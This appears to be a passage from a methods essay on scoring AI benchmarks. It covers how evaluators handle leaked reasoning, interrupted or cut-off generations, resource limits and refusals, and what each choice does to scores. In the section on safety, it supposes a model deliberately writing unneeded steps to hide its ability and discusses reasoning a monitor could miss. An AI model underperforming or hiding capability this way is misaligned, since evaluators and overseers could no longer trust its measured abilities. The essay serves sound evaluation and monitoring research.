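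That conclusion is hard to accept, because tossing a coin would score about 50%. To score 3% with valid answers, the model would have to recognise the right label nearly every time and then give the other one. It is far more likely that hardly any of its outputs counted as valid answers, perhaps because it kept reasoning. To rule out a formatting problem, the study tried three differently worded prompts, including one that demanded exactly one word, and Kimi scored 0% with all of them. But stricter wording can't rule out a formatting problem if the model doesn't follow the instructions. The 3% may measure how often Kimi complied and reveal almost nothing about what it could have answered.

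### Detecting reasoning that gets through

To detect reasoning in replies to two-fact questions, an evaluator can search for the intermediate answer. Balesni and colleagues did this only for replies that contained the correct final answer. Checking only those replies is harmless if the evaluator counts leaked reasoning as wrong, since a wrong reply scores zero anyway. Under the drop rule, however, it causes one-sided exclusion, because correct answers with reasoning are removed from the denominator while wrong ones stay in it.

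Searching every reply would not entirely fix this. The Olympics question from the SOCRATES dataset depends on the year Scarlett Johansson was born, 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model that writes "1984, United States" and one that misremembers the year and writes "1988, South Korea" have both shown their reasoning, but a search for "1984" finds only the first reply. The search therefore catches successful reasoning more often than failed reasoning, and the exclusion stays lopsided unless a person or a second model checks the replies for reasoning of any kind.

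Searching for a name can misclassify answers. It keeps "the former Beatle's wife, Yoko Ono", which states the intermediate step in other words. It also discards "Yoko Ono, the widow of John Lennon", although models write from left to right and a name that comes after the answer can't have helped to produce it. Arithmetic is even harder to filter, because a multiplication can be done in many ways and there is no single intermediate result to search for.

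Some text helps a model without containing any reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had Qwen3 235B produce filler before its answer, such as a run of Fibonacci numbers unrelated to the problem. A check for named steps would not exclude answers with this kind of filler. Across three artificial tasks, filler could raise the model's score compared with answering immediately, though by less than ordinary visible reasoning did. The effect depended heavily on the kind of filler. In one version of the multiplication task, Fibonacci numbers added 1.5% to accuracy, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero.

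Whether the rule should allow answers that contain filler, such as a list of Fibonacci numbers, depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers studying what a model computes in a single step would want to reject these answers, but those testing whether a monitor could miss dangerous work would want to allow them, because the filler gives the monitor no information about the problem being solved.

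### One hundred answers under four rules

Suppose a model is instructed to answer 100 questions without reasoning. It follows the instruction on 50 and gets 10 of them right. On the other 50, it writes out steps anyway and gets 30 right. Assume the evaluator detects every answer that contains reasoning.

| Treatment of answers with reasoning | Calculation | Score | What the score assumes about direct answers to those 50 questions |
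|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 40 of 100 | 40% | The same 30 would be right |
| Count them as wrong | 10 of 100 | 10% | None would be right |
| Drop only the right ones | 10 of 70 | 14.3% | One in seven of the 30 would be right, and none of the 20 |
| Drop them all | 10 of 50 | 20% | One in five of the 50 would be right |

In the last column, each score is treated as an estimate of the forced-answer score from the previous section, which is what the model would have got if it had answered every question directly. None of the four assumptions comes from the data. One-sided exclusion relies on the oddest assumption, since it treats the two groups of answers differently for no reason related to what the model can do unaided.

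One-sided exclusion always gives a score at least as high as counting the answers as wrong and no higher than dropping them all, but it makes the no-reasoning score depend on the quality of the forbidden reasoning. A newer model might answer exactly as before without reasoning but do better with it, getting 45 of those 50 questions right. Counting those answers as wrong would still give 10%, and dropping them all would still give 20%. Dropping only the right ones would now give 10 of 55, or 18.2%. This increase of almost four points would look like a gain in unseen ability, even though the model had only improved at reasoning in the open.

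### The SOCRATES results

As worded, Yang and colleagues' rule for forbidden reasoning removes only correct answers. They tested 41 models on their SOCRATES dataset, which has 7,232 two-fact questions. Without visible reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4%, just above GPT-4o's 7.6%. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the rule affects newer models in the same way.

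If the rule had removed a tenth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's questions, counting them as wrong would lower its score from 8.4% to about 7.6%. The general finding that these models seldom combined two facts unaided would still hold. The ranking of the two models is less certain, because a correction of that size to Claude's score alone would make their scores equal.

Success rates also varied widely by question type. The best models succeeded more than 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. Exclusions could not plausibly explain this gap, because raising a true 6% to 80% would require discarding more than nine tenths of the country questions. But the average does depend on the mix of question types, so a rule that removed more questions of one type than another would shift a model's overall score with no change in its ability.

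Yang and colleagues also report a roughly threefold gap between their procedure and a looser one. The two procedures use different questions as well as different exclusions, so the gap can't be attributed solely to discarding answers that contain reasoning. Much of the work on SOCRATES went into removing questions that a model could get right by guessing or by having seen the first and last items together in training. Measuring the rule's effect would require scoring the same outputs to the same questions with and without it.

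### Comparing models on the same questions

Comparing models only on questions that are usable for all of them, as Yang and colleagues did, also gives every model the same mixture of countries and years, but it doesn't undo one-sided exclusion. Suppose the model in the table is compared with a second model that always answers directly and gets 30 of the 100 questions right, including 20 that the first model got right by reasoning. The one-sided rule removes all 30 questions that the first model got right by reasoning from both models' results. Each model has 10 right answers on the remaining 70 questions, so both score 14.3%, even though the second gave three times as many correct direct answers on the full test. The second model lost 20 of its correct answers because the first model broke the rules on those questions, which were probably among the easier ones.

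The common set of questions, those usable for every model, also shrinks as more models are compared. If each of 41 models lost a random 5% of the questions, only about 12% would remain usable for all of them, or some 880 of 7,232. Models tend to lose the same questions, so the real loss would be smaller. The set still depends on which models are in the comparison, and adding one model that loses many questions can change every model's score. Comparing two models at a time keeps more questions, but the scores no longer fit into a single ranking.

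### Filtering by what the model knows

Balesni and colleagues focused on preventing reasoning, so how they scored answers that still contained it matters less in their main experiment. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models did well with visible reasoning but no better than chance without it. The paper doesn't specify whether a correct reply that named the spouse counted as wrong or was excluded from the total. Either rule would give a score near zero, because the models gave almost no correct direct answers.

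Llama 3 8B correctly answered roughly 20% of the questions that required combining one real fact with one invented fact, without visible reasoning. The evaluators had restricted the model's output to valid answers, and it could not have learned a shortcut in training because the people in the questions didn't exist. The 20% is therefore better evidence of unseen reasoning than a higher score from a test that lets models write freely and then discards answers containing reasoning.

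Balesni and colleagues' test on real-world facts has looser controls. They told the models to reply with a single noun phrase, and a GPT-4o judge checked whether the reply contained the expert's answer. A judge checking only for that would pass a reply that named John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They scored each model only on questions for which it knew both single facts, so that ignorance of a fact wouldn't look like a failure to combine two. This filter is reasonable, but it gives each model its own set of questions. A larger model that knows more obscure facts also has to combine them, which may be harder. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the gap between scores with and without visible reasoning may be narrowing as models grow. Scores on a common set of questions would test this more fairly.

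The real-world questions came from a set of 82,020 that Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built for *Hopping Too Late* (2024), a study of where inside a model each of the two facts is looked up. They selected cases by what the model knew and did not check whether it had written out its reasoning. The models had to complete a sentence such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leaves less room for reasoning than a question does.

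Biran and colleagues first removed questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For example, a model that completed "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" was evidently guessing a famous name. This filter excluded between 10% and 14% of each model's questions. They then formed two groups from the remaining questions. In one, the model correctly answered both the combined question and the question about the first fact. In the other, it correctly answered separate questions about each fact but got the combined question wrong.

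For Llama 2 7B, the groups contained 388 and 351 cases. The first group's 52.5% share of the total is not a success rate, because Biran and colleagues selected up to 100 cases of each type for the first group and 50 for the second to keep the groups similar in size. This selection is fine for studying how a model works internally, but it removes any information about how often the model succeeds.

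### Asking again with the forbidden route closed

An evaluator can find out what the rejected answers would have been. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic corrected its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The test allowed reasoning, but the problem was similar because the model had reached some correct answers in a way its designers didn't intend.

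For the version with several cooperating agents, Anthropic found 11 such answers, blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again. Eight of the 11 were still right. For the single-agent version, it found three more and marked them incorrect. Each correction removed three right answers, so both scores fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57% for the multi-agent version and from 83.97% to 83.73% for the single-agent version. Had Anthropic also marked the 11 as incorrect, the multi-agent score would have fallen by nearly 0.9 points. These changes are small because few answers were affected, but counting all 11 as wrong would have treated eight questions as failures even though the system answered them correctly without the leaked material.

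The equivalent in a no-reasoning test would be to re-ask the questions on which the model reasoned, this time letting it only complete "The answer is". In the 100-answer example, that means 50 more generations. If five were right, the score would be 15 of 100. An ordinary retry, by contrast, leaves the model free to reason again and keeps whichever attempt complies. Forcing an answer can still understate how well the model does without reasoning, so it would help to also force answers to some of the questions it had answered directly and check that its accuracy on those doesn't drop.

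Measuring how much reasoning changes a model's score also requires a rule for which responses to count when the model is allowed to reason. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* ran GPT-5 with medium reasoning on the same problems as its main experiment. In a task on adding binary numbers, between 3% and 25% of the responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format, and the study counted them as incorrect. Dropping them would have raised accuracy by as much as 0.58 (where 1 is perfect) on problems of intermediate size. This would not have changed the model's overall grade on any task, but it would have greatly changed any estimate of how much reasoning helps at those sizes.

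### Which error matters for safety

Suppose a developer considers monitoring good enough as long as the model solves no more than 15% of a set of dangerous tasks without visible reasoning. With the 100 answers above, the model scores 10% and passes if answers with reasoning count as wrong. It also passes under one-sided exclusion, with a score of 14.3%, but it scores 20% and fails if the evaluator drops every answer with reasoning.

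Counting answers that contain reasoning as wrong can understate what the model can do without written reasoning. For a safety case, this is the more dangerous error, because the developer would trust a monitor to catch work that the model doesn't need to write down. Discarding those answers can overstate the ability if the model follows the instruction to omit reasoning mainly on questions it finds easy. That error usually leads to extra precautions, though a developer might also give up on monitoring that would have worked.

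Dropping answers is not a reliable way to be cautious, however, because a model may write out steps from habit on questions that it could have answered at once. If this were true of all 30 questions in the example that the model got right with reasoning, the true figure would be 40%, twice what the drop rule gives. A model that wanted to hide its ability could also write out unnecessary steps deliberately.

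The unfiltered score of 40% is a better upper bound, as long as writing out the steps never turns an answer that would have been right into a wrong one. This is plausible for most reasoning, although the filler experiments showed that text before an answer can do harm. If the unfiltered score is below the developer's limit, the evaluator doesn't need to detect leaked reasoning. If it is above the limit, as it would be for DeepSeek V3.1 on the competition problems, the evaluator has to prevent the model from writing out its reasoning and measure again, because discarding answers can't show how the model would have done without that reasoning.

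## Experiments on retrying interrupted and cut-off generations

Some generations are invalid only because a lost connection, a failed machine, or a limit on tokens, time or memory stopped them. Long generations are more likely to be interrupted than short ones, so replacing interrupted generations changes the mix of answers that the evaluator grades. This effect, called length bias, occurs even though retrying seems fair when the model broke no rule.

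### How retries favour short answers

Suppose interruptions strike at a constant average rate, whatever the model is writing. The chance that a generation fails is then:

1 − exp(−duration / mean time between interruptions)

Suppose a model takes one minute to answer a question half of the time and ten minutes the other half, on a service with an interruption every 15 minutes on average. Interruptions stop 6% of the one-minute generations and 49% of the ten-minute ones. If the evaluator restarts each interrupted generation, many of the long ones are replaced by short ones, and the long replacements are often interrupted too. Once every attempt has produced an answer, only 35% of the answers are long, down from 50%. Dropping the interrupted generations would give the same 35%, because both rules keep only the generations that finish.

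Unlimited retries therefore give s, the accuracy of valid generations. If long and short answers to the same question differ in accuracy, the interrupted answers are missing not at random, and s differs from the accuracy without interruptions.

### DeepSeek's warning and remedy

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical paper on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models of that name, calls it "mathematically incorrect" to regenerate unfinished requests from scratch, because of length bias. The warning is about training, in which the models learn from large numbers of answers they have written. Interruptions are routine because DeepSeek's scheduler can halt any job to free processors for more urgent work, and hardware failures are common. If the system restarted each interrupted answer, short answers would be overrepresented and the model would gradually learn to write less.

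DeepSeek's system instead logs every token as soon as the model produces it. When the scheduler halts a job, the system also saves the model's cache of intermediate results, so the model can later continue from the last token without reprocessing the earlier text. If a hardware fault destroys the cache, the system rebuilds it from the logged tokens. DeepSeek also describes a slower alternative, regenerating the answer with the same random seed. This is correct only if the software is fully deterministic and its output doesn't depend on which other requests are processed at the same time.

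Agents need a record of their actions as well as the text they generate. DeepSeek logs each command an agent runs and its result. After an interruption, it replays the stored results instead of running the commands again, because some commands have a different effect the second time.

Regenerating an answer from scratch doesn't always introduce bias. *TailSieve* (2026), a method for speeding up the generation of training answers, sends some requests to a separate group of processors and regenerates them there. Its analysis finds that this causes no length bias if the model stays fixed and a fixed rule selects the requests using only their prompts. Interruptions break that condition because the chance of an interruption depends on the length of the particular answer.

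### A simulation with 100,000 texts

Grabowski (2026) tested the size of the effect in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*. He gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in the series, the same prompt 100,000 times, asking for a piece of literature in a randomly chosen form. Haikus made up 73.2% of the texts and averaged 15 words, while novel chapters made up 11.5% and averaged 503 words.

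He then simulated interruptions every 31 seconds on average, which made 10% of requests fail, and retried the failed requests until they succeeded. By the formula above, a haiku of average duration (2.38 seconds) fails 7.4% of the time, and a chapter of average duration (11.52 seconds) fails 31.0% of the time.

| | Without interruptions | With interruptions and retries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
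| Mean length in words | 73.5 | 59.4 | −19.2% |
| Texts of 600 words or more | 2,904 | 1,961 | −32.5% |
| Novel chapters | 11,499 | 8,919 | −22.4% |

The share of chapters fell about as much as the formula predicts. Roughly 69% of chapters survive a first attempt, compared with 90% of all texts, so their share should fall by about 23%.

The simulation measured length, not accuracy, so it can't show what retries do to a benchmark score. Its prompt also produced chapters 34 times as long as haikus, and answers to one benchmark question are unlikely to vary that much in length. Real faults often come in bursts, but the formula assumes a constant rate.

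### When retries raise a score and when they lower it

Grabowski suggests that an interrupted request may have been stuck in a loop or following a wrong approach, in which case a retry gives the model a second chance. In the example with one-minute and ten-minute answers, suppose the short answers are right 80% of the time and the long ones 40%. The model would score 60% without interruptions and 66% with unlimited retries. If the two percentages were swapped, unlimited retries would lower the score from 60% to 54%.

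Most of the evidence from reasoning models supports the first case. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) generated several answers to each question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. Choosing the answer with the longest reasoning lowered average accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points compared with a random choice, depending on the model. On mathematics, choosing the shortest raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points in almost all cases. The comparison excluded unfinished reasoning, so it probably understates how badly the longest attempts do.

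*Re²* (2026) attributes the pattern to early mistakes. It cut off wrong answers after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had models continue from there. The more of the wrong answer a model was given, the less likely it was to recover.

*ShorterBetter* (2025) gives figures from which the effect on a score can be estimated. It generated ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For the same problem, wrong answers from a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters were on average 5,910 tokens longer than right ones. When interruptions are rare, unlimited retries raise the score on a question by roughly:

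p(1 − p) × (extra length of wrong answers) / (mean length between interruptions)

Here p is the model's accuracy without interruptions, and both lengths are in tokens. An interruption every 100,000 tokens would stop about a tenth of 10,000-token generations. With p at 0.5, the gain is then 1.5 points. Questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong gain nothing, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller. It could still change which of two closely matched models scores higher, especially if only one ran on an unreliable service.

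Comparisons that pool answers to different questions are weaker evidence, because hard questions may need longer answers. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. According to the study, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from difficulty and how much from errors that the extra length introduces.

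Difficulty can affect scores even without length bias. Suppose every answer to a hard question takes 45 minutes, on the same service with an interruption every 15 minutes on average. Only 5% of generations finish. Because the answers are all equally long, unlimited retries would cause no length bias on this question, but they would take an average of 20 attempts. With a limit of five generations, the model delivers an answer 23% of the time. As with model A's hard questions, counting unanswered questions as wrong lowers the score, and dropping them raises it.

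### Faults that an evaluator can safely retry

A fault that occurs before the model has written anything can't depend on the length of its answer. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) allowed one further attempt at each of 92 requests for which the provider had returned only rate-limit errors and no output. The evaluators could identify these requests because they had recorded every response, including the failed ones.

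Replacing a whole run is another way to avoid selecting individual answers by length. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which tests how well AI systems learn over a long series of tasks, excluded two runs in which the provider had returned no answer to 26 and 12 tasks respectively, and replaced each with a new run. For three of its methods, 9 to 11% of requests failed or were cancelled during the first four runs, compared with 2 to 3% during the next four, so it used the later runs. Replacing runs is sound if the evaluator decides from the error log before looking at the scores.

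Restarting an agent that has worked for hours is expensive. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, resumes interrupted runs instead. The built-in resume function of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was unreliable, so the evaluators gave a new session the old session's transcript, cut to 140,000 characters if it was longer. This method is less exact than DeepSeek's and may put long runs at a disadvantage, since only they lose part of their history. *ResearchGym* also deducts the estimated cost of the crashed session from the agent's budget, so an interruption doesn't give the agent extra resources.

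### Token limits

Unlike a network fault, a token limit is part of the test conditions. If an evaluation measures what a model can do with 16,000 tokens, a model that uses them all without answering has failed. Retrying after it hits the limit would introduce the strongest possible length bias, because the evaluation would keep every generation that finishes within the limit and discard every one that doesn't.

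Evaluators don't always treat interrupted and cut-off generations separately. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), a study of shortening the reasoning that agents carry forward, replaced three generations that had hit a length limit and one that had hit a provider error. But it also compared the results with and without the replacements.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, show how much an average score can depend on whether cut-off generations are excluded or scored as zero. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 200 traditional Chinese medicine cases, with two tasks per case and partial credit from 0 to 1. They instructed the model to check each possible diagnosis against the evidence. They report that it used all 16,384 tokens without reaching a conclusion in 22% of cases on one task and 29% on the other, and they scored these as zero.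 The model averaged 0.532 and 0.486 on the cases it completed, which works out at about 0.415 and 0.345 over all 200 cases.

Including the unfinished cases reverses one of their comparisons. They note that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score without those cases, 0.532, is above the best published score for a model without their instructions, which is about 0.475 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. When the unfinished cases are included, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores below Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither comparison is firm, because the older score comes from a different selection of 50 cases.

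Liu and colleagues argue that more tokens would not have helped. They didn't record token counts, so they inferred them from running times. Of the 102 cases without a readable answer, 92 ran for about as long as it takes to use the full token limit, while the other 10 stopped within a minute and were formatting failures. A finished answer needs fewer than 1,000 tokens, so they conclude that the model was not converging on one. That doesn't follow, because the limit also has to cover any working the model does before answering. In a later round with a limit of 32,768 tokens, only 37 of 1,200 generations reached the limit without producing an answer. The provider's model had changed in the meantime and the prompt was slightly different, so the larger limit may not explain the whole improvement, but the result is a reason to think that more tokens would have helped in some of the earlier cases.

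Unequal token limits also complicate Liu and colleagues' main result, a gain of about 0.27 from the added instructions. The model had 32,768 tokens with the instructions and 8,192 without them. On the cases it always answered without the instructions, adding them lowered its score by almost 0.09. To check whether the larger limit explained the gain, Liu and colleagues looked at cases in which the instructed model finished quickly enough to have used fewer than 8,192 tokens, and the gain remained. However, this selects cases on which the instructed model did well. A stricter check would have kept every case and scored the slower generations as zero.

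An evaluator can also ask for an answer just before the limit. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, compared this with a plain cut-off for 30 openly available models on two sets of mathematics problems. To ask for the answer, they stopped the model 25 tokens early, added a message saying that time was up, and let it complete the phrase "Therefore, the final answer is:". Under tight limits, this method scored higher than a plain cut-off for every dataset and prompt style. This method comes close to measuring the forced-answer score directly.

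The token limit can change which model scores higher. With a plain cut-off at 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5 14B solved 79.0% of the harder problems and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size solved 78.6%. With 8,192 tokens, the reasoning model solved 87.4%, though the extra tokens made no difference to its score on the easier set of school problems. Very tight limits also reversed the usual advantage of larger models. When the models were told to reason step by step and asked for an answer at 175 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B solved 48.1% of the school problems and the 14B version solved 39.0%, partly because the larger model wrote longer solutions. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones use far more tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports reasoning tests of its most thorough mode with a context window of 384,000 tokens, which covers both the question and the output, and its programming agents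 had 512,000.

### Time limits

How much a model can generate within a time limit depends on the speed of the service as well as the model. Based on the running times in Liu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated about 181 tokens per second in August 2026 and a little over 100 in September. A 90-second limit would have allowed roughly 16,000 tokens in August and 9,000 in September. Readers can learn little from a limit given in seconds unless the evaluator also reports the speed.

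Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses. Anthropic didn't measure this formally. If this explanation is right, slow responses can cause wrong answers without producing an error that would trigger a retry.

### Memory limits and infrastructure noise

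Anthropic ran an experiment on memory and processor limits after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test system. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any task that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

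Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. System errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% when agents could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% without a cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement, a statistically significant difference.

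Anthropic found no significant change in the success rate as limits rose to three times the recommended amount (p = 0.40). It concludes that most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, so raising the limits this far made the test more stable without making it easier. The scores alone don't establish this. Almost 4 of the 6 points gained came above the threefold setting. Below it, the success rate rose by about 2 points while errors fell by 3.7 points, which is also consistent with success in about half of the attempts that no longer crashed. Anthropic's conclusion therefore rests mainly on its observation that the agents in the crashed runs were not on their way to a solution.

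The evidence that the limit changed the test is clearer above the threefold setting. Errors fell by only 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so at least 2 points must have come from attempts that would not have crashed. With more memory, agents could install large software packages and run demanding tests. In one task that involved fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing a standard set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any solution code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. A strict limit favours the second approach, and dropping or retrying the crashes would hide that difference.

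Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the shutdown threshold separately. It advises leaving a gap wide enough to absorb brief peaks but narrow enough that scores at the two levels don't differ by more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a threshold of three times the recommended amount reasonable. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match.

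The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten generations each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A single run could easily have missed a difference this small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, so a retry at that setting won't necessarily repeat an agent's first attempt.

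## Refusals, blank answers and unreadable outputs

Unlike a lost connection, which usually leaves an error in the log, a refusal or a blank answer often leaves no sign of its cause, and evaluators disagree about how to score it. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 236 questions written by experts in language, literature and philosophy, and scored every missing answer as zero. They also published enough counts to recalculate some scores under another rule.

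### One model with 757 failures

Foster and colleagues tested the models twice. In the second run, each model answered up to ten rewordings of 222 of the questions, 2,131 prompts in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded each response from 0 to 2 against an expert's ideal answer. A model's score is the percentage of possible points it earned.

Of the 36,227 responses, 860 (2.4%) contained no answer. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, a small model from the French developer Mistral, produced 757 of these, leaving 35.5% of its prompts unanswered. Claude Fable 5 gave no answer 47 times, Gemma 4 26B 29 times and GPT-OSS 120B 27 times. The other 13 models always produced an answer.

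Ministral Reasoning failed on every version of 23 questions and on some versions of many others. The table compares it with Ministral Instruct, a model of the same size that had no failures.

| Treatment of Ministral Reasoning's failures | Questions | Reasoning | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all 757 as zero | 222 | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Drop only the 23 questions it never answered | 199 | 21.5% | 28.3% |
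| Drop every failure | 199 | 29.8% | 28.3% |

Foster and colleagues report the first and last rows, and the 21.5% can be calculated from them. Dropping every failure adds 10.5 points to Reasoning's score and puts it ahead of Instruct. Most of the increase comes from questions that Reasoning answered in some wordings but not in others.

The increase doesn't seem to come from failures being concentrated on hard questions. If they were, pooling all 1,374 answers would give a clearly higher score than averaging within each question first, but both methods give about 30%. The 23 lost questions were also only slightly harder than the rest for Instruct, which scored about 24% on them.

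Reasoning answered every question in the first run, so that run gives a rough idea of how it would have done without failures. Human experts graded the first run and gave Reasoning 29.7% and Instruct 34.9% on the same 222 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol graded more strictly than the humans. Foster and colleagues quote scores from both graders for seven other post-trained models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were 3.9 to 11.5 points lower. A similar reduction would put Reasoning between 18% and 26%. This estimate is loose because the two runs used different wordings and settings, but it suggests that 29.8% is too high. Reasoning's lead over Instruct under the drop rule is therefore weak evidence that Reasoning is the better model.

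### When the model may not be to blame

The first run also casts doubt on the zeros. Ministral Reasoning had no failures in 236 responses at a temperature of 1, and 757 in 2,131 at a temperature of 0. The failed records contained token identifiers, the numbers that stand for word fragments, but no readable text. Rewording is an unlikely cause, because 13 other models answered all the same prompts. The temperature setting or the software that turns the numbers back into words is more likely, and neither has much to do with how well the model analyses literature.

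*JMed48k* counts software errors, refusals and unreadable replies as wrong answers. This rule prevents models from gaining by abstaining. It also means evaluators do not have to decide what caused each blank, a decision that could favour one model over another.

A software error reveals nothing about a model's medical knowledge. Such errors would do little harm to a ranking if they were equally common for all models, but models run on different services with different faults. On the 9,905 questions without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.5% and GPT-5 scored 95.1%. About 40 extra software errors for GPT-5, spread evenly across the 11 professions tested, would produce that gap. The same number of errors would make little difference to the comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4.20, which scored 82.4%.

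A fairer version of the rule would retry failures that can be traced to software in the log and count only the rest as wrong. Some of LALA's blanks look suitable for a retry. In the first run, four requests to Gemma 4 26B failed because the reply lacked the field that should have held the answer. When the cause can't be found in the log, counting blanks as wrong is defensible, provided the evaluator publishes the number of blanks for each model. Readers could not have detected Ministral Reasoning's problem from LALA's 2.4% average alone.

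*JMed48k* also excludes 93 questions because the Japanese health ministry withdrew them or published no usable official answer. This exclusion can't favour any model, because it doesn't depend on anything a model wrote.

Counting refusals as wrong can distort the results of the second part of *JMed48k*, which asks each image-based question a second time without its images. The drop in accuracy is meant to show how much a model relies on the images. Proprietary models lost 5.7 points on questions for physicians and 39.8 on questions for public health nurses. A model that sensibly replies that it can't answer without the image scores zero, while a model that guesses is sometimes right. The cautious model then appears to rely more on images than the guesser, even if both interpret them equally well.

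### Accuracy over all questions and over attempted ones

The count-as-wrong rule prevents a model from gaining by abstaining, but it rewards guessing. On a question with five options, a random guess earns a fifth of a mark on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Accuracy over attempted questions has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by answering only what it finds easy. The two are linked:

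accuracy over all questions = share attempted × accuracy over attempted questions

Suppose one model attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another attempts 30 and gets 24 right. The first has the higher success rate on all questions (60% to 24%), but the second has the higher success rate on attempted questions (80% to 60%). The first model gives 40 wrong answers and the second gives 6, but neither success rate shows this directly. A reader can work out the number of wrong answers only if the evaluator publishes at least two of the share of questions attempted, the success rate on all questions, and the success rate on attempted questions.

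The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an attempt. In one LALA question, the user has misunderstood a metaphor in a folk song and so wants risqué anime suggestions. GPT-OSS 120B and two small Llama models refused without discussing the metaphor. A larger Qwen model also declined to recommend any anime, but it explained the metaphor, which was the point of the question. Another question rewrites Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot. GPT-5.6 Sol read the passage as possibly suicidal and offered crisis advice. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" would probably miss the crisis response and might wrongly discard Qwen's answer.

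Foster and colleagues count any response containing text as an answer and only blanks as missing. To measure the effect of blanks, they rescored the first run using only questions to which all 17 models had returned text. On the 222 questions used for the main comparison, no score moved by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight models kept their places. Claude Fable 5 rose from 72.3% to 73.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64.4% to 63.4%, partly because the check also removes a model's good answers to questions that another model left blank. Excluding two more questions that some models had refused in words then lowered the top three scores by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

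So in that run the choice of rule hardly mattered, but comparing models only on questions they had all answered was wasteful. Only 41 of 4,012 responses (about 1%) were blank, but they affected 39 of the 236 questions (17%). Mistral's base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, left 22 of the blanks. At least 20 of the 39 questions were lost because of that model alone, although its score of 2.5% was low enough to place it near the bottom without them.

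### When rewording causes a refusal

Refusals are harder to handle when the experiment can cause them. In one task from the rewording study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a model judged which of two medical passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none, although all three received the same prompts.

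One evaluation counted refusals separately from unreadable replies. Of 1,000 requests to Sonnet, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 a reply that the program couldn't read. Counting both refusals and unreadable replies as format failures would give a failure rate of 41.7%, compared with 22.4% among the 751 requests that Sonnet didn't refuse. Companies also label refusals differently. Anthropic's interface marks them as a "refusal", while many others report a "content filter". A program that recognises only one company's label would record no refusals for companies that use a different one.

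Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement between the two wordings, because the judge finished its reply. They exclude refusals, because the provider stopped the process before the judge gave any verdict. They considered treating refusal as a third verdict, but a judge that refused everything would then show perfect agreement between the two wordings.

Dropping refusals can also overstate a judge's consistency, because rewording a request can change whether the judge answers at all. Suppose a judge assesses 100 items under two wordings. It gives the same verdict under both wordings on 80 items. On the other 20, the second wording leads it to give the opposite verdict on 5 and refuse 15. If the evaluator drops the refusals, the verdicts match on 80 of 85 items, or 94%. But the second wording changed the judge's response on 20 items, and dropping the refusals hides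 15 of them.

Comparing judges only on items that all of them answered doesn't fix this, because the rewording partly determined which items those were. Statisticians call this selection on a post-treatment variable, because the treatment, here the new wording, affects what remains in the sample. The same problem can distort medical trials if a drug's side effects make some patients leave before the final measurement.

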